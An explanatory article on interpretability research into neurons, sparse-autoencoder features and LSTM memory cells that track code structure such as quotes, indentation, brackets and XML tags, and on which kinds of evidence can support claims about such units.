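# Neurons and other units that respond to code structure in language models

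## What does it mean for a unit to respond to code structure?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Much of the text these models train on is code, which has rules that prose mostly lacks. An opened XML tag has to be closed, a Python block lasts exactly as long as its indentation, and a quotation mark changes the meaning of everything up to the next quotation mark. To predict code well, a model must carry some of this information from one line to the next, and since about 2015 researchers have found single parts of models whose activity rises and falls with it. The earliest were memory cells in recurrent networks, an older design. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, lists quotes, line lengths and brackets among the things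 those cells tracked. Most of the parts found later are in transformers, the design behind today's language models.

A unit is anything in a model whose activity at each position in the text is a single number. The claim that a unit "responds to closing tags" can mean at least four different things. The evidence for it can range from a few highlighted snippets of text to an experiment in which someone changes the unit's activity and observes the effect on the output. Distinguishing these meanings and kinds of evidence requires some background on how a transformer works.

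### From characters to scores

A language model receives text as tokens, not characters. Before training, developers build a tokenizer, a fixed procedure that splits text into strings common enough to have their own entry in the vocabulary. Common words and pieces of code are single tokens, and rarer ones are split into several. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied how seven models close brackets. In all seven, a run of one to four closing parentheses is a single token, while a run of five takes two or more. Many tokenizers treat spaces the same way, so an indent of eight spaces is one token and an indent of four is another, and nothing in the tokens shows that one indent is twice as long as the other. Tags tend to be split into pieces (`</`, then a name, then `>`), but tokenizers differ in where they split them.

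If eight spaces are one token, a unit that is merely active on that token can look as if it tracks indentation depth. If `))))` is one token, the model in practice has to get the number of closing parentheses right in a single prediction.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and each head weights those tokens in its own way. An opening `<name>` can affect what the model computes at a closing `</` forty tokens later only through these heads. The feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and its elements are the neurons.

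Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out what a neuron does. Without the indices it comes to two lines:

a = g(x · w_in)

contribution to the residual stream = a × w_out

Here x is the residual stream at the current token, w_in and w_out are vectors that stay fixed after training, and g is a simple function, which in the original transformer turns negative numbers into zero. The product x · w_in measures how well the current state matches the neuron's input pattern. The result, a, is the activation, which is the number people plot to show a neuron responding to a piece of code. The neuron then adds its output vector to the stream, scaled by a, so its contribution can vary in size but always lies along the same line. In the gated layers of many current models, a is a product of two readings and can be well below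 zero, in which case the neuron's contribution points in the opposite direction to its output vector. Rai and colleagues found one such neuron among the 131,072 in CodeLlama-7b. It promotes a single closing parenthesis when its activation is negative and longer runs of them when it is positive.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix, which holds one vector u for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, or logit, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities. Because neurons' contributions to the residual stream add up, a neuron with activation a and output vector w_out directly adds a × (w_out · u) to a token's score, apart from a rescaling just before the end. Computing w_out · u for the whole vocabulary therefore shows which next tokens the neuron promotes. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*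 (2020) proposed an influential interpretation in which the input weights detect a pattern in the text so far and the output vector represents the tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

### Neurons and features

Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds strongly to closing tags may respond just as strongly to something that nobody thought to check.

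One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition: the model represents more things than it has neurons, so it spreads each thing over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many things. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis for large language models. Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation that polysemantic neurons can also arise without a shortage of neurons. Their example has four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token, and a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model gets A right and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Because the second loss is lower, training on next-token prediction can favour polysemantic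 neurons.

The usual way around this is a sparse autoencoder. It is a second network, trained afterwards, that rewrites each vector x of the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The d's are the directions, which normally far outnumber the entries of x, and b is a constant. Each f is the strength of one direction at the current token and is never negative. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the f's, which pushes nearly all of them to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and trained autoencoders on them with between 512 and 131,072 directions. A direction found this way is called a feature, though Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly for any structure in the activations that corresponds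 to a concept and affects the output. Researchers hope that a feature responds to one thing where a neuron responds to several.

A feature is not a neuron. Often it is not even a combination of neurons, because many autoencoders take the residual stream as their input, and the residual stream has no neurons. No nonlinear function acts on its coordinates one at a time, so another set of axes would work just as well. Public databases often label features as neurons anyway. Neuronpedia, a site that lists units with descriptions written by language models, describes one of 131,072 features from the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B with "This neuron responds to leading indentation spaces at the start of code lines". Its description of a Gemma 2 27B feature begins "The neuron is triggered by long runs of whitespace".

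It is also not clear that features are a better unit than neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that could carry subject–verb agreement. About 200 neurons did so almost perfectly, and the comparable set of features was no smaller. Neurons did worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those used the summed output of the feed-forward layer instead of the activations inside it, which alone makes the sets about a hundred times larger. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) ran the same tests on neurons and features and found similar scores. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the features also reproduced only about 70 percent of the variance in the layer's output, while the neurons reproduce all of it because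 they are the layer itself. Neither study looked at tags or indentation in particular, but a finding is not weaker just because it concerns a neuron rather than a feature.

### One fragment, four kinds of unit

Take a file that holds a scrap of XML and then a scrap of Python:

```
<config>
  <name>run</name>
</config>

def closes(line):
    if line:
        return "</" in line
```

This example assumes a tokenizer that treats each `<`, `</`, `>`, word, quotation mark and run of spaces at the start of a line as one token. Real tokenizers would split some of this differently. The example has four hypothetical units, and a hurried reader might label any of them "closing tags".

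A token detector is active on certain tokens whatever surrounds them, and this one is active on `</`. A state unit stays active while a condition holds, here that at least one XML element is open. The strength of a depth unit grows with the number of structures still open, here XML elements. An output unit makes certain next tokens more likely. This one favours tag names such as `name` and `config`, so it is active where a tag name ought to come next. Ideal specimens would have these activations just after the model has read the token in the first column:

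| Token | Token detector | State unit | Depth unit | Output unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `<` of `<config>` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `>` of `<config>` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `<` of `<name>` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `>` of `<name>` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| `run` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| `</` of `</name>` | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| `>` of `</name>` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `</` of `</config>` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `>` of `</config>` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
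| eight spaces before `return` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `</` in the Python string | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the first `<`, only the output unit is active, because a tag name comes next. The `>` that completes `<config>` opens an element, so the state unit switches on and the depth unit goes to 1. Both hold their values across the line break and the two spaces. The depth unit reaches 2 at the end of `<name>`, and the word `run` changes nothing. At the `</` that follows, all four units are active and the depth unit is at its peak. All four are active again at the `</` on the third line, where the depth is 1. They are all at zero in the first two lines of Python after the XML. In the last line, `</` is just two characters that a program searches for, and only the token detector is active.

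So the four units agree at both real closing tags, and the top-activating snippets for each could easily include `</name>`. Neuronpedia has a GPT-2 Small feature labelled "closing HTML tags", which could be any of the four judging by the label alone. Other inputs distinguish them. The Python string separates the token detector from the other three, and an opening `<` separates the token detector from the output unit. A third nested element raises the depth unit's activation but leaves the state unit's unchanged. A less obvious test is to put a page of plain text inside `<name>`. A depth unit's activation should stay constant, while the activation of a unit that tracks distance since the last tag will change.

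The Python half allows the same exercise with indentation. On the eight spaces before `return`, four other units could all be active: a detector of the eight-space token, a state unit for being inside a function, a depth unit at 2, and an output unit for words that begin a statement. If the file is reindented with two spaces per level, the last line starts with four spaces, so the detector stops firing while the depth unit should stay at 2. On a line that continues an open bracket and has eight spaces only for looks, the detector fires but the depth unit should not rise, since no new block has opened. The fragment can also help test whether a unit tracks nesting in general or only in XML, since only a general unit would rise in both halves.

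The four kinds overlap. Token, state and depth describe what makes a unit active, while output describes what its activity does. In the neuron formula, w_in determines the first and w_out the second, so a neuron that is active on `</` and favours tag names is both a token detector and an output unit. Its activations, on any choice of inputs, cannot by themselves show that it favours tag names, because two neurons could have identical activations on every text and still have quite different output vectors.

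### What each kind of evidence can show

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort the methods using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Methods on the lowest rung only observe, for example by checking whether the activity goes together with closing tags. Methods on the second rung intervene, testing whether changing the activity changes the output. The third rung concerns what would have happened on one particular input, and is mostly out of reach. Evidence from the first rung cannot support a claim on the second, but people make such claims without noticing. In a pilot study of 185 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half used wording stronger than the method behind them, typically verbs such as "encodes". Language models did the grading and agreed with each other only moderately,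 so the share is approximate. The ladder sets the broad order of the methods, and the order within a rung is a matter of judgement.

The weakest evidence comes from the strongest-activating examples, the dozen or so snippets on which a unit is most active. They can suggest a hypothesis but are poor for testing it. Ferrando and colleagues relay a warning about "interpretability illusions", where the top of a unit's activation range may suggest one interpretation and the middle another. Such a list also necessarily omits every closing tag on which the unit was inactive.

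Activation statistics partly solve this problem. They are computed over a large body of ordinary text and give, for instance, the share of all `</` tokens on which the unit is active and the share of its activity that falls on other tokens. Even the overall activation rate is informative. According to Neuronpedia, the whitespace feature of Gemma 2 27B is active on 0.011 percent of tokens, or about one in 9,000. That seems too rare for a unit that covers every long run of spaces in a collection with a fair amount of code.

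A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as nesting depth, from a model's activations. Because the researcher chooses the property and the texts, a probe can separate depth from line length or position in the file, which snippets seldom do. High accuracy shows that the information can be extracted from the activations. The probe may have learned part of the task itself, so careful researchers also train one on scrambled labels for comparison. The model may not use the information the probe finds, and a probe that reads a whole layer does not identify any single unit.

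The logit lens is the first of these methods to give information about the output side. It multiplies a vector from the middle of the model by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. For a single neuron, this is the product w_out · u from earlier. Joshi and colleagues group it with probes because it doesn't change anything in the model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that it favours some tokens regardless of input, is unreliable in early layers, and fails altogether on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. A newer method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change would travel through the remaining layers. The Llama indentation feature shows the problem with skipping those layers. The tokens it favours most on Neuronpedia include " Buffett" and " Atlantis", all with nearly equal and tiny scores. Either the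 feature works through later layers or it does very little, and the logit lens cannot distinguish between these cases.

Ablation provides interventional evidence. The researcher replaces a unit's activation with zero, or with its average over many texts, and measures what the model then does worse. The average is usually safer because, as Arora and colleagues point out, a zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to also ablate the same number of random units and to check behaviours that should not change. Ablating our imaginary output unit should make the model worse at predicting tag names after `</` but not at predicting `return`. A lack of effect is only weak evidence that the unit is unused, because later parts of a model sometimes compensate for its loss. If the model does get worse, the unit mattered for those prompts, but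 this doesn't show that it represents depth.

Steering can come closer to that. The researcher sets or scales the unit's activation and checks whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts. Suppose the model has just closed the last open element, and someone raises the depth unit from 0 to 1. The model should produce one more closing tag. A unit that only helps with fluent XML in general would not have that effect. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a proposal for standards of evidence about models' explanations of themselves, makes the general point in a chain of inequalities: "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". It recommends a control for the identity of the variable, in addition to a check that something changed. For the depth unit, this could mean setting it to 2 and to 3 and counting the closing tags each time.

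Steering can also give weak evidence. Increasing an output unit's activation far enough will make the tokens it promotes more likely, because the formula guarantees a direct push towards them. This reveals little about what the unit does at its normal strength. Even a clear result doesn't show that the unit is the only one of its kind, since other units may do the same job in parallel.

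## What did the first studies find in recurrent networks?

A recurrent network reads text one piece at a time. At each step, it updates its state, a vector of fixed length, and uses it to predict what comes next. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) showed that such a network could write realistic Wikipedia text with long-range structure, but this finding was about the network's output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) looked at the state itself and found single memory cells that tracked quotation marks, comments and indentation. As far as they knew, nobody had shown such cells before in a network trained on real text.

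Their networks predicted single characters, so each quotation mark or tab was a separate input. They shuffled the source files of the Linux kernel and joined them into one text of 6,206,996 characters. For contrast, they also used *War and Peace*, which is about half as long and has almost no markup. They trained three kinds of recurrent network on each text, varying the size and using one to three layers, and then examined the LSTM (long short-term memory) networks.

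### How a memory cell works

An LSTM has a hidden vector h, which the rest of the network reads, and a second vector c. Each entry of c is a memory cell. For a single cell, the update at each character is:

c_new = f × c_old + i × g

h = o × tanh(c_new)

The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old value remains, the input gate i sets how much of a new value enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the result reaches the rest of the network. The new value, g, is between −1 and 1, and tanh maps any number into that range. The network recomputes f, i, o and g at every character from the current input and the previous h.

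Karpathy and colleagues call it a simple exercise to write down weights that make a cell track whether it is inside a quoted string. One solution keeps the cell at +1 inside a string and at −1 outside. On any character except a quotation mark, f is 1 and i is 0, so the cell keeps its value. On a quotation mark, f is 0 and i is 1, so g replaces the old value. The same character opens and closes a string, which means that g must have the opposite sign to whatever the cell held before. The previous h carries that information. With o at 1, it is tanh(1) = 0.76 inside a string and −0.76 outside, and a weight of −10 on it gives a g very close to −1 or +1. On the text `x="hi";` the cell then does this:

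| Character | f | i | g | Cell afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x` | 1 | 0 | ignored | −1 |
| `=` | 1 | 0 | ignored | −1 |
| `"` | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| `h` | 1 | 0 | ignored | +1 |
| `i` | 1 | 0 | ignored | +1 |
| `"` | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| `;` | 1 | 0 | ignored | −1 |

This is a state unit, and the length of the string doesn't affect it. But real gates only come close to 1, so the stored value decays. With no new input, a cell with f at 0.99 keeps a tenth of its value after 230 characters, while one with f at 0.999 keeps about 80 percent.

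The same rule makes the cell a counter if f stays at 1 when something new enters. Suppose g is +0.3 on an opening brace and −0.3 on a closing brace, and i is 1 for both and 0 for everything else. As three blocks open, the cell rises from 0 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and it falls again as they close. After the squashing, the rest of the network receives 0.29, 0.54 and 0.72. Steps of 1 would work less well because the network would receive 0.76, 0.96 and 0.995, and the values for depths two and three would be almost the same.

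This counter is a depth unit, and in well-indented code its value rises with indentation. But a cell that doesn't track blocks could produce the same pattern by adding 0.3 for every tab at the start of a line and resetting to zero at every line break. In C, braces delimit blocks and the compiler ignores indentation, so the two cells' values would differ on a badly indented file.

### The cells in the Linux network

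Karpathy and colleagues looked for cells like these by colouring each character of a text by the value of tanh(c) for one cell. In their best networks, one cell was active inside quotes, others were active inside comments and strings or in the parentheses after an `if`, and one became more active as a block's indentation increased. The activation of a line-length cell started high after each line break and declined with every character, which is useful in *War and Peace*, where the lines break about every 70 characters.

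The quote cell held its state through a passage of about 230 characters. This was surprising because training passed errors back through only 100 characters, so it could not directly reward the network for retaining information any longer. As Thomas (2025) explains in *Revisiting Karpathy’s 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'*, the network reads 100 characters, adjusts its weights, and continues from the same place with its state intact, so only the error signal stops at the boundary. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cells first developed on short quotations and then generalised to long ones. The switch described above makes this plausible, since weights that hold a value for 50 characters will often hold it for 230. Their record of training also fits this explanation, as the LSTM's predictions at first most resembled those of a model that uses one previous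 character, and later those of models that use two, three and four.

Karpathy and colleagues also measured the gates of all the cells, not only the ones they had singled out. Several cells had a forget gate above 0.9 almost all the time, and the paper describes these cells as nearly perfect integrators. No cell discarded its contents at every step. These results make long memory look common in the network, but a cell whose forget gate stayed at 0.9 would lose nearly all of its contents within 50 characters. The measurement also does not show what any of the cells stored.

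### XML and the readable five percent

Thomas's title refers to a widely read essay Karpathy published the same year. In the essay, Karpathy trained an LSTM on 96 megabytes of raw Wikipedia data, which includes XML. The network sometimes generated whole page records, with an invented title, numbers and date, and closed every tag in the correct nested order, with `</contributor>` before `</revision>` and `</revision>` before `</page>`.

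Wikipedia's page records all follow much the same template, so a network can get far by learning which line usually follows which, and this one may not have kept track of which tags were open. In the published sample, an `<id>` element occurs three times and something different follows each time, but each has a different indent, so the network could have chosen the next line from the indent alone. A network trained on the LaTeX source of a mathematics book had less of a template to rely on. It opened a `proof` environment and closed it with `\end{lemma}`, and it opened a list that it never closed. Karpathy thought the opening and closing were too far apart for the network to keep track of, and noted that larger models made fewer such mistakes.

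The essay also shows cells from the Wikipedia network. One was active inside web addresses. Another was active inside wiki links, which begin with `[[`, and it switched on only at the second bracket, so it wasn't simply detecting the `[` character. Karpathy estimated that about 5 percent of cells had learned something readable, which would be about 77 cells in a network with three layers of 512. He gave no criterion for "readable", so the figure is best taken as the impression of someone who had looked at many cells.

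### Does the network use what it remembers?

Karpathy and colleagues compared their LSTMs with a 20-gram model, which predicts the next character from statistics about only the last 20. On kernel code, the best LSTM had an average loss of 0.84, against 0.889 for the 20-gram model (lower is better), although the 20-gram model's file took up 3 gigabytes and their largest network only 11 megabytes. They call this weak evidence that the network uses information from more than 20 characters back, because the 20-gram model's smoothing method was designed for words and may not suit characters.

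The breakdown by character is more convincing. In the 2016 workshop version of their paper, Karpathy and colleagues list the ten characters on which the LSTM had its largest advantage in kernel code. These include both braces, the closing parenthesis, the closing square bracket and the tab.

They then looked at closing braces alone, grouped by the distance to the matching opening brace. The LSTM gave the correct closing brace a higher probability than the 20-gram model did at every distance. Its lead grew up to a distance of about 60 characters and then stayed roughly constant, out to 400. They took the plateau as a possible sign that the LSTM has trouble keeping track of braces beyond about 60 characters.

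The plateau is hard to interpret. It suggests that the LSTM retained some information about the block after 60 characters, because its lead should otherwise shrink at distances where the opening brace is also outside the 20-gram model's context. But that information need not include the brace itself. A network that stored only the indent of the previous line could often predict a closing brace, and equally well whether the block had opened 60 or 400 characters earlier.

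Even on the favourable reading, the comparison shows only that the LSTM as a whole carries structural information and that this improves its predictions. The coloured text shows that the activations of certain cells rise and fall with the structure. Nobody switched off the quote cell to check whether the network then failed to close strings. Both results would look the same if hundreds of other cells carried the same information in a less readable form.

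A second weakness of the pictures is that the researchers chose them. Karpathy and colleagues do not report how many quotations the quote cell missed, or how often it was active outside one. Two years earlier, Hermans and Schrauwen had counted failures in *Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained recurrent networks without memory cells on Wikipedia text, in sequences of 250 characters. In one example, which resembles the quote cell, a network with five layers kept the closing parenthesis likely throughout a phrase of 296 characters, and the top layer contributed most to this. But they also gave each network 2,000 openings that ended in `(` and let it continue the text. They counted a failure if the network produced no `)` within 500 characters, or if it opened a second parenthesis first. The two five-layer networks failed in 12 and 16 percent of cases, and an ordinary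 one-layer network failed in 28 percent.

Hermans and Schrauwen also report that the five-layer network usually forgot an open parenthesis at the first full stop, ignored parentheses that began a sentence, and could not handle nested ones. The 296-character example alone doesn't reveal these failures. The quote cell may fail in similar ways, for instance at escaped quotation marks, and the published pictures aren't enough to rule this out. Hermans and Schrauwen also performed a kind of ablation by setting a whole layer's direct contribution to the output to zero, but they looked at the general quality of the text and did not trace parentheses to any single neuron.

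### What later work showed about counting

The indentation cell raises the question of whether a recurrent network can count or only imitate counting over the range it saw in training. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) partly answers this with mathematics, showing that it depends on the kind of network. An LSTM can count without a built-in limit by the method above, with f and i at 1 and g at +1 or −1. Training can reach and hold these extreme values fairly easily. The GRU, a popular simplification of the LSTM, has no separate memory cell. Its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a value between −1 and 1, so it never leaves that range, and with finite precision it runs out of distinguishable values. The simplest recurrent networks have the same problem because they squash the whole state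 into a fixed range at every step.

To test whether networks learn the counter in training, Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with ten cells, to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, like n opening parentheses followed by n closing ones. The training strings went up to n = 100. The LSTM classified strings correctly up to n = 256, and the activation of one of its cells rose through the a's and fell through the b's. Beyond that length, it began to accept strings with one b too many, because its steps up and down were not exactly equal. The GRU made this mistake from n = 39, well within its training range.

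Other studies found counters by plotting the activity of cells. *LSTMVis* (2016), which presents a tool for exploring hidden states, used an artificial language of parentheses and digits with at most four levels of nesting, and several hidden states followed the level. The digits had to match the current depth, so training rewarded tracking depth more directly than usual. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) reports cells that count brackets of one type, and of six types when each type only has to balance separately, so that `([)]` is acceptable. When two types had to nest properly, the plotted network seemed to use a complicated counting strategy, which failed.

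XML requires tags to nest properly, and counters are not enough to check this. Weiss and colleagues prove that a simplified counter machine, which can add, subtract and check for zero as it reads, cannot recognise palindromes around a central marker. Nested tags with two names have this form. For example, `<a><b>x</b></a>` without the angle brackets and slashes is a, b, x, b, a. One counter per name can track how many elements of each name are open, but not which one opened last. The proof applies to counter machines and leaves open whether an LSTM can do better by other means.

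An unlimited counter may not matter for ordinary code, which seldom nests very deeply. In Karpathy and colleagues' results on the Linux kernel, a three-layer GRU had the lowest loss, 0.829, slightly better than the best LSTM. Any advantage the LSTM gets from unlimited counting did not show up in the average loss on 300,000 characters of C.

### Why a transformer has to do it differently

A transformer has no memory cell to carry the value "inside a string" from one token to the next. As Thomas explains, it takes in the whole sequence at once. If one of its neurons is active on all 230 tokens of a long string, the model has computed separately at each one that the string is open. The neuron's activations might look just like those of the LSTM's quote cell, but an explanation of how the neuron works has to include the attention heads that supply its input.

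Recurrent networks and transformers can also make different errors. In C, the character constant `'"'` contains a quotation mark that does not open a string. The simple switch above would flip there and stay wrong until something corrected it. A transformer's neuron could be wrong on one token and right on the next, because its value is not carried over from the previous token. Counting differs even more, because an LSTM can count a hundred open brackets in a hundred steps, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers and must combine information from all the earlier brackets at once.

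## Which units respond to opening and closing tags?

For transformers, the easiest tag units to find are features on Neuronpedia, whose records include labels for opening tags, closing tags, angle brackets and XML declarations. Five examples:

| Model | Layer | Label | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 8 | "HTML tags in the form of closing tags and attributes" | 0.017% of tokens |
| Pythia-70M | 2 | "XML or HTML closing tags and document structure elements" | 0.088% |
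| Gemma 2 27B | 34 | "JSX/XML/HTML opening tags" | 0.000% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 11 | XML markup, including the `<?xml` declaration | 0.097% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 11 | "angle-bracket tag delimiters" | 0.001% |

Each label is a hypothesis, and such labels are sometimes clearly wrong. The activation rates alone make two of these labels hard to take literally. For the Gemma feature, Neuronpedia lists a sample of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. If the rate was measured on that sample, a value that rounds to 0.000 percent means the feature was active on at most 15 tokens. The passages come from the Pile, a training dataset that contains plenty of code, so a feature that responded to opening tags in general would be active far more often.

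The Llama feature for delimiters has a similar problem. Another feature in the same layer is labeled as responding to whole tags such as `<head>` and `</body>`, and Neuronpedia lists its activation rate as 0.008 percent. Every tag has two delimiters, so the delimiter feature should be active at least as often, but its rate is about an eighth of that. Each feature probably responds to a set of tags narrower than its label.

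Activation rates are harder to compare across models because they were measured on different text. The GPT-2 feature is active on about one token in 5,900 in web prose, and the Pythia feature on about one in 1,100 in the Pile.

According to the logit lens, the tokens that these features promote fit the labels to varying degrees. For the Pythia feature, Neuronpedia lists `></` and `thead` (an HTML tag name) among the top ten, along with " cleft" and " sod". The GPT-2 feature from layer 8 promotes `)</` and ` <`, but also "Hello". These two may partly be output units for markup. The Gemma feature mostly promotes tokens such as `)}` and `);`, which close JavaScript expressions. This would make sense in JSX, a format that mixes tags into JavaScript, but not in ordinary XML. On Neuronpedia, the XML feature in Llama has " Huffington" near the top of its list, with a tiny score, and a GPT-2 feature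 labelled "HTML closing tags", from the attention output of layer 7, promotes " Mayer" and "imar". These last two lists don't support the labels, though a feature that works through later layers could produce the same lists.

### The missing causal test

No one appears to have published an experiment that ablates or steers a tag neuron or tag feature and checks what happens to the tags the model writes.

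*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) is one of two studies that come close to answering this question. It zeroes features tied to a single token in eight pairings of a model with a set of autoencoders, and that token's score falls in all eight. A feature tied to `</` might well behave the same way, but a lower score for `</` would not show that the feature tracks open elements.

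The other study is about an angle bracket, though not one that belongs to a tag. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces. Each piece, which they call a subcomponent, reads one direction in the activations and writes along another. Its activity at each token is a single number, so it is a unit, but it is neither a neuron nor a feature. They gave the model the text `< u , v`, which looks like mathematical notation, and it predicted `>` with a probability of 0.547. Then they removed subcomponents:

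| Removed | Probability of `>` |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| One feed-forward subcomponent in layer 2 | 0.243 |
| One feed-forward subcomponent in layer 3 | 0.158 |
| Both of these | 0.046 |
| Attention output subcomponents in layer 1, at `v` | 0.015 |
| Attention output subcomponents in layer 2, at `v` | 0.02 |
| All but one of the attention output subcomponents in layer 3 | 0.498 |

Without the two feed-forward subcomponents, the model still predicts that something will close, but it shifts towards `)` and other delimiters. Removing the attention output of layer 2 has a similar effect, raising the probability of `)` from 0.079 to 0.279. These parts therefore seem to carry information about which kind of bracket is open. The layer 1 result is less specific, because the most likely next token becomes the end-of-document marker. Layer 3 serves as a rough control, since removing most of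 its attention output has little effect. These results all come from one short prompt.

Bushnaq and colleagues also looked at the texts on which each subcomponent is active. One subcomponent in the attention output of layer 1 is active mainly while a `<` remains open. That would make it a state unit, but it is also active just after a backslash, which is unrelated. It is still the closest match in any of this work to the hypothetical state unit for open XML elements.

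### What closing a tag demands

An open `<` always ends in `>`, so the model only has to track which kind of bracket is open. A closing tag also needs a name, which in XML can be almost any string. If a file contains `<customer_ref>`, the model has to get that name from the opening tag, which may be hundreds of tokens back, and only attention heads can do this. A neuron that is active on `</` can make tag names in general more likely, but it can favour the right one only if attention has already brought that name to the current position. HTML has a fixed list of names, and some are so common that a model could often be right by predicting `</a>` without using the opening tag.

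The best-known mechanism for copying a name is the induction head. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define it by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text, and A occurs again, the head makes B more likely. In the small models where they worked out the mechanism, it takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each token. When A occurs again, the later head uses this information to attend to the token that followed A before, which is B, and raises B's score. The mechanism doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it works even for names that did not appear in the model's training data.

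In a flat list, an induction head gives the right answer:

```
<li>tea</li><li>milk</li>
```

Assume that `</` and each name are single tokens. At the second `</`, the head looks for what followed the previous `</`, finds `li` and copies it. Now take one element nested in another:

```
<a><b>x</b></a>
```

At the first `</`, the head has nothing to copy, because no closing mark has occurred yet. At the second, it finds the earlier `</`, which was followed by `b`, and promotes `b`, even though `b` has already closed and the next name should be `a`.

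Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in larger models match similar tokens as well as identical ones. In `<a><b></b></a>`, a head that treated `<` as similar to `</` could find the name after the latest `<`. This would give the correct name, `b`, at the first closing tag, but it would give `b` again at the second, where the correct name is `a`. To get `a`, the model needs some record of which elements have closed.

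A model can close tags correctly without tracking nesting if the file repeats itself. If `</b></a>` appears earlier in the file, an attention head that matches the last few tokens, `</b></`, instead of only the last one would find `a` without any record of nesting. Wikipedia's page records repeat in this way, so a better test of nesting would use new tag names in a new order. *Unmask the State* (2026) includes a task of roughly this kind for diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens. The model is given `<article><em>` and has to produce `</em></article>`. The task tests only the model's output, so it can't identify the units involved.

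A head can also look as if it matches delimiters when it is doing induction. In a small test on a character-level transformer trained on texts by Nietzsche, one of the 24 attention heads strongly raised the score of a quotation mark whenever it attended to one, which suggested that it paired quotation marks. But on a handful of handwritten sentences, it turned out to be an induction head, attending to whatever had followed the previous occurrence of the current character. The same head raised the score of `)` when it attended to `(`, but it couldn't tell open brackets from closed ones. In `A (B (C) D`, it attended more to the second `(`, which had already been closed, than to the first, which had not. In nested tags such as `<a><b></b></a>`, the same mistake would produce `b` where the final `a` belongs.

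In principle, a transformer can do this. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) gives a construction with D + 1 layers that checks brackets nested up to D levels deep. In each of the first D layers, every token attends to the nearest unmatched brackets on either side and is marked as matched if one of them is its partner. In the example above, `<b>` and `</b>` are matched in the first layer, so in the second layer `</a>` attends past them to `<a>`. A model that is writing the text must instead find the last unmatched opening tag before it writes the closing one. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (2020) measures whether trained networks do this. For example, after the `]` in `([])`, at least one head should attend most strongly to `(`.

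Trained language models have attention heads that look back to an opening delimiter. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes one that specialises in brackets, quotation marks and other symbols. An automated classifier classified 98 percent of this head's examples as properly nested pairs. When the model is about to predict a closing delimiter, the head mostly attends to the matching opening one. But ordinary text has little deep nesting, and if no other delimiter has opened in between, the matching delimiter is also the most recent opening one.

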